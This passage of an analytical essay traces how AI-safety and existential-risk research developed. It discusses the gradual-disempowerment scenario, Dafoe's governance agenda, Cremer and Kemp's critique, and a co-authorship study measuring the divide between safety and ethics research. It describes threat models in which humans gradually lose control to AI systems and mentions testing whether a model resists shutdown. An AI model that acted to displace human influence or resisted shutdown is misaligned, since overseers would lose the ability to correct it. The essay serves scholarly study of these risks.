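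Nobody has to plan this loss of human influence, and it can happen even if every machine does exactly what its owner asks, so aligning each system with its owner would not prevent it. People might also grow richer for much of the process. Suppose that households spend 70 of every 100 units an economy produces. If production rises tenfold and households spend 100 of the 1,000 units, they are over 40 per cent richer, but nine-tenths of the economy now serves something else. Kulveit and colleagues would still regard this as an enormous loss of human potential, an idea for which they cite Ord, so they were extending the philosophers' definition rather than rejecting it.

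The third step is open to doubt. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states funded by oil revenue, which often give little attention to their citizens. But Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Good institutions may outlast the conditions that produced them, although Norway, unlike the state in the scenario, still needs its people as workers and soldiers.

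Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts are too deterministic because they include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process, and show society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. He expects people to respond to what they think AI will do, perhaps long before it happens, and thinks the resulting conflicts could change the outcome. This is a fair criticism of how confidently the scenarios are stated, but Kulveit and colleagues did consider resistance. They expected it to fail because AI would improve surveillance and because economic pressure would spread to politics and culture. By their account, people have the most power to resist at the beginning, when governments still need them but the danger is hardest to see.

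Bostrom had already considered gradual loss. His "whimpers" of 2002 were futures in which civilization slowly loses what made it valuable. In *Superintelligence* he imagined a society full of economic and technological marvels with nobody left to enjoy them, which he compared to a Disneyland without children. But a whimper begins only after people have become posthuman, while the process in *Gradual Disempowerment* could start in an ordinary office. The newer idea spread quickly, and by August 2025 *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* included gradual loss of control among its routes to catastrophe.

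### Power and government

Power might also pass to a few people instead of to machines. The philosophers discussed the extreme version, in which a dictator uses superintelligence to rule forever. They gave less attention to milder concentrations of power, such as a few companies controlling a technology everyone needs.

Questions of power and legitimacy may have been left aside partly because they are hard to describe as risks of harm. Suppose a company's AI decided every parole case in a country, more fairly and accurately than judges do. It might harm nobody, but prisoners could still ask what right the company had to decide. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that such questions don't fit naturally into their definition of AI safety, so even a field that adopted this broader definition could neglect them.

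The best counterexample is Allan Dafoe, the political scientist who led the governance group at Bostrom's institute. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, divided the subject into the technical landscape, the politics of AI, and the institutions people would ideally create. Alongside misaligned superintelligence, he listed totalitarian rule that nobody could overthrow, war between great powers, and the erosion of human values by competition. The last of these resembles the idea of gradual disempowerment, which appeared seven years later. He had also told an audience at Stanford that the work must draw on "the full body of social science", according to CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution*. In a 2019 talk, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, he included legitimacy and inclusiveness in his definition of good governance.

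The philosophers' institute therefore did not ignore politics. Its research agenda shows which questions somebody thought important, but it is weak evidence of how many people went on to study them. The agenda also appeared thirteen years after the institute opened.

### Who decides what humanity's potential is?

Carla Zoe Cremer, then at Bostrom's institute, and Luke Kemp, then at the Cambridge centre, published the best-known criticism from inside the field, *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argued that the field's methods were "not yet fit for purpose" and might even increase harm. They mainly criticised the "techno-utopian approach", their term for a combination of utilitarianism, transhumanism and longtermism. In the 2024 version, they objected that this approach defines existential risk as the loss of a very large quantity of value, that most people don't share the values it assumes,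 and that it is undemocratic because it suits elites who are adding to the risk.

Suppose everyone on Earth voted to stop developing new technology and live comfortably as they are. In 2002, Bostrom would have classed the result as an existential catastrophe, but someone who thinks humanity has the right to choose its own future would call the decision legitimate.

In *The Precipice*, Ord proposed that humanity reach safety first and then spend a long time reflecting on what kind of future it wants. This avoids imposing a transhumanist goal, but it doesn't fully answer Cremer and Kemp. People have to decide now how much money to spend on reaching safety, and longtermists justify a large amount by how valuable the future could be. People who don't expect or want such a future may reasonably refuse to spend as much on safety.

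Cremer and Kemp proposed separating the study of how humans might go extinct from the ethical question of whether and why extinction would be bad. They also wanted a more diverse field and more democratic policy recommendations. That separation is sensible, since a historian and a utilitarian can agree about how a pandemic spreads. Democracy is harder to apply, because the future people who have most to lose can't vote, and present voters may care too little about them. This is a reason to represent future people somehow, but it doesn't entitle a small group of philosophers to speak for them.

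### How divided are the fields?

In December 2025 Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the gap between research on AI safety and on AI ethics. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, and used a language model to remove irrelevant papers. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms, and 609 both.

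They then looked at who had written papers together, counting only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the set. Of these collaborations, 83.1 per cent stayed within one field. If the two fields were the same size and people chose co-authors at random, the figure would be about 50 per cent.

The division is probably real, but 83.1 per cent is less exact than it looks. About half of these authors had used terms from both fields. A joint paper counts towards each author's record, so co-authors could never be pure specialists in different fields. The calculation must therefore assign at least some mixed authors to one field, and the percentage depends on how it does so.

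Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 5 per cent of authors were on 88.1 per cent of the shortest routes between the fields, and took this as a sign that the connection is fragile. This finding is weaker, because the figure was still 86.4 per cent when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random. It mostly shows that a few prolific people connect the whole network. A better sign of separation is that only 16.9 per cent of pairs with one author from each field were within five steps of each other, compared with the 21.5 per cent expected by chance.

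The study also can't show whether philosophers caused the division, because it begins in 2020 and leaves out preprints and online forums. Its filter also puts AI governance and the moral status of AI under ethics, so a conference paper that followed Dafoe's agenda or Bostrom's work on digital minds would be counted as ethics, not as part of the field Dafoe and Bostrom helped to build.

### What caused the gaps?

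In *Existential security*, Hobson (2023) largely blames the "objectivism" of research on existential risk on the field's intellectual history, including its roots in Enlightenment rationalism and its relatively limited engagement with sociology and social theory. Objectivism here means, roughly, treating risks as plain facts that don't depend on who describes them. Kasirzadeh suggests that the longtermism of Bostrom, Ord and Yudkowsky may have put off people concerned with ethical risks. She also gives a technical reason, which is that the older arguments were about agents that learn from rewards, while research on ethical risks covered many other kinds of system.

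A particular set of philosophical views probably influenced which questions seemed urgent. Philosophy as a whole is a less likely cause, because political philosophers have studied power and justice for centuries, and Kasirzadeh, Harding and Kirk-Giannini are all philosophers. Scientists were also involved from the start, as Sundaram points out in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*.

Funders' influence is an alternative explanation for the neglect of politics, though only a partial one. According to Transformer, effective altruists dominate the funding of AI safety, and Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. (It is also Transformer's main funder.) Cremer wrote that some senior scholars had privately advised her and Kemp not to publish, partly for fear of losing such funding. Her account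 is first-hand but comes from one side of a dispute. Funders don't fully explain the neglect, since Open Philanthropy was also among the supporters that Dafoe thanked in the *GovAI Annual Report 2018*. The philosophers also influenced funders, as the debate over *Superintelligence* helped to change Holden Karnofsky's mind.

Researchers' training and the tractability of the questions may matter as much. A computer scientist can test within weeks whether a model resists shutdown, but has no obvious way to test whether it makes a society less democratic. Roytburg and Miller report a similar complaint from engineers, who find calls for "justice" hard to turn into changes to a model.

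Safety researchers also work largely outside universities, so they have fewer chances to meet sociologists and historians. They often say academic publishing is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, told the publication Transformer that "three months at the frontier is like three years" elsewhere. But universities share responsibility for this separation, because until recently most academics dismissed AI safety as a fringe concern.

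These explanations overlap, but they make different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophical origin | People who came to the field through Bostrom or Ord neglect social questions more than others do | Compare them with colleagues who have the same training and funder but came through engineering |
| Funders' priorities | Research topics change when the money does | Compare work before and after FTX collapsed, and work paid for by governments and by philanthropists |
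| Technical training | Computer scientists avoid social questions whatever they think about extinction | Compare them with social scientists in the same organization |
| Tractability | A neglected topic grows once people can measure it | See whether studies of gradual disempowerment multiply after someone finds a good measure of human influence |
| Separation from universities | Safety researchers in universities study a wider range of topics | Compare them with researchers at nonprofits that have the same funder |

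Nobody seems to have made these comparisons. Grant records would be the most useful starting point, especially if funders released the applications they rejected. If funders had turned down many proposals for work on power or present harms, they would bear much of the responsibility. If hardly anyone had applied, the cause would lie earlier, in what researchers had read, what they knew how to do, or what they expected funders to want.
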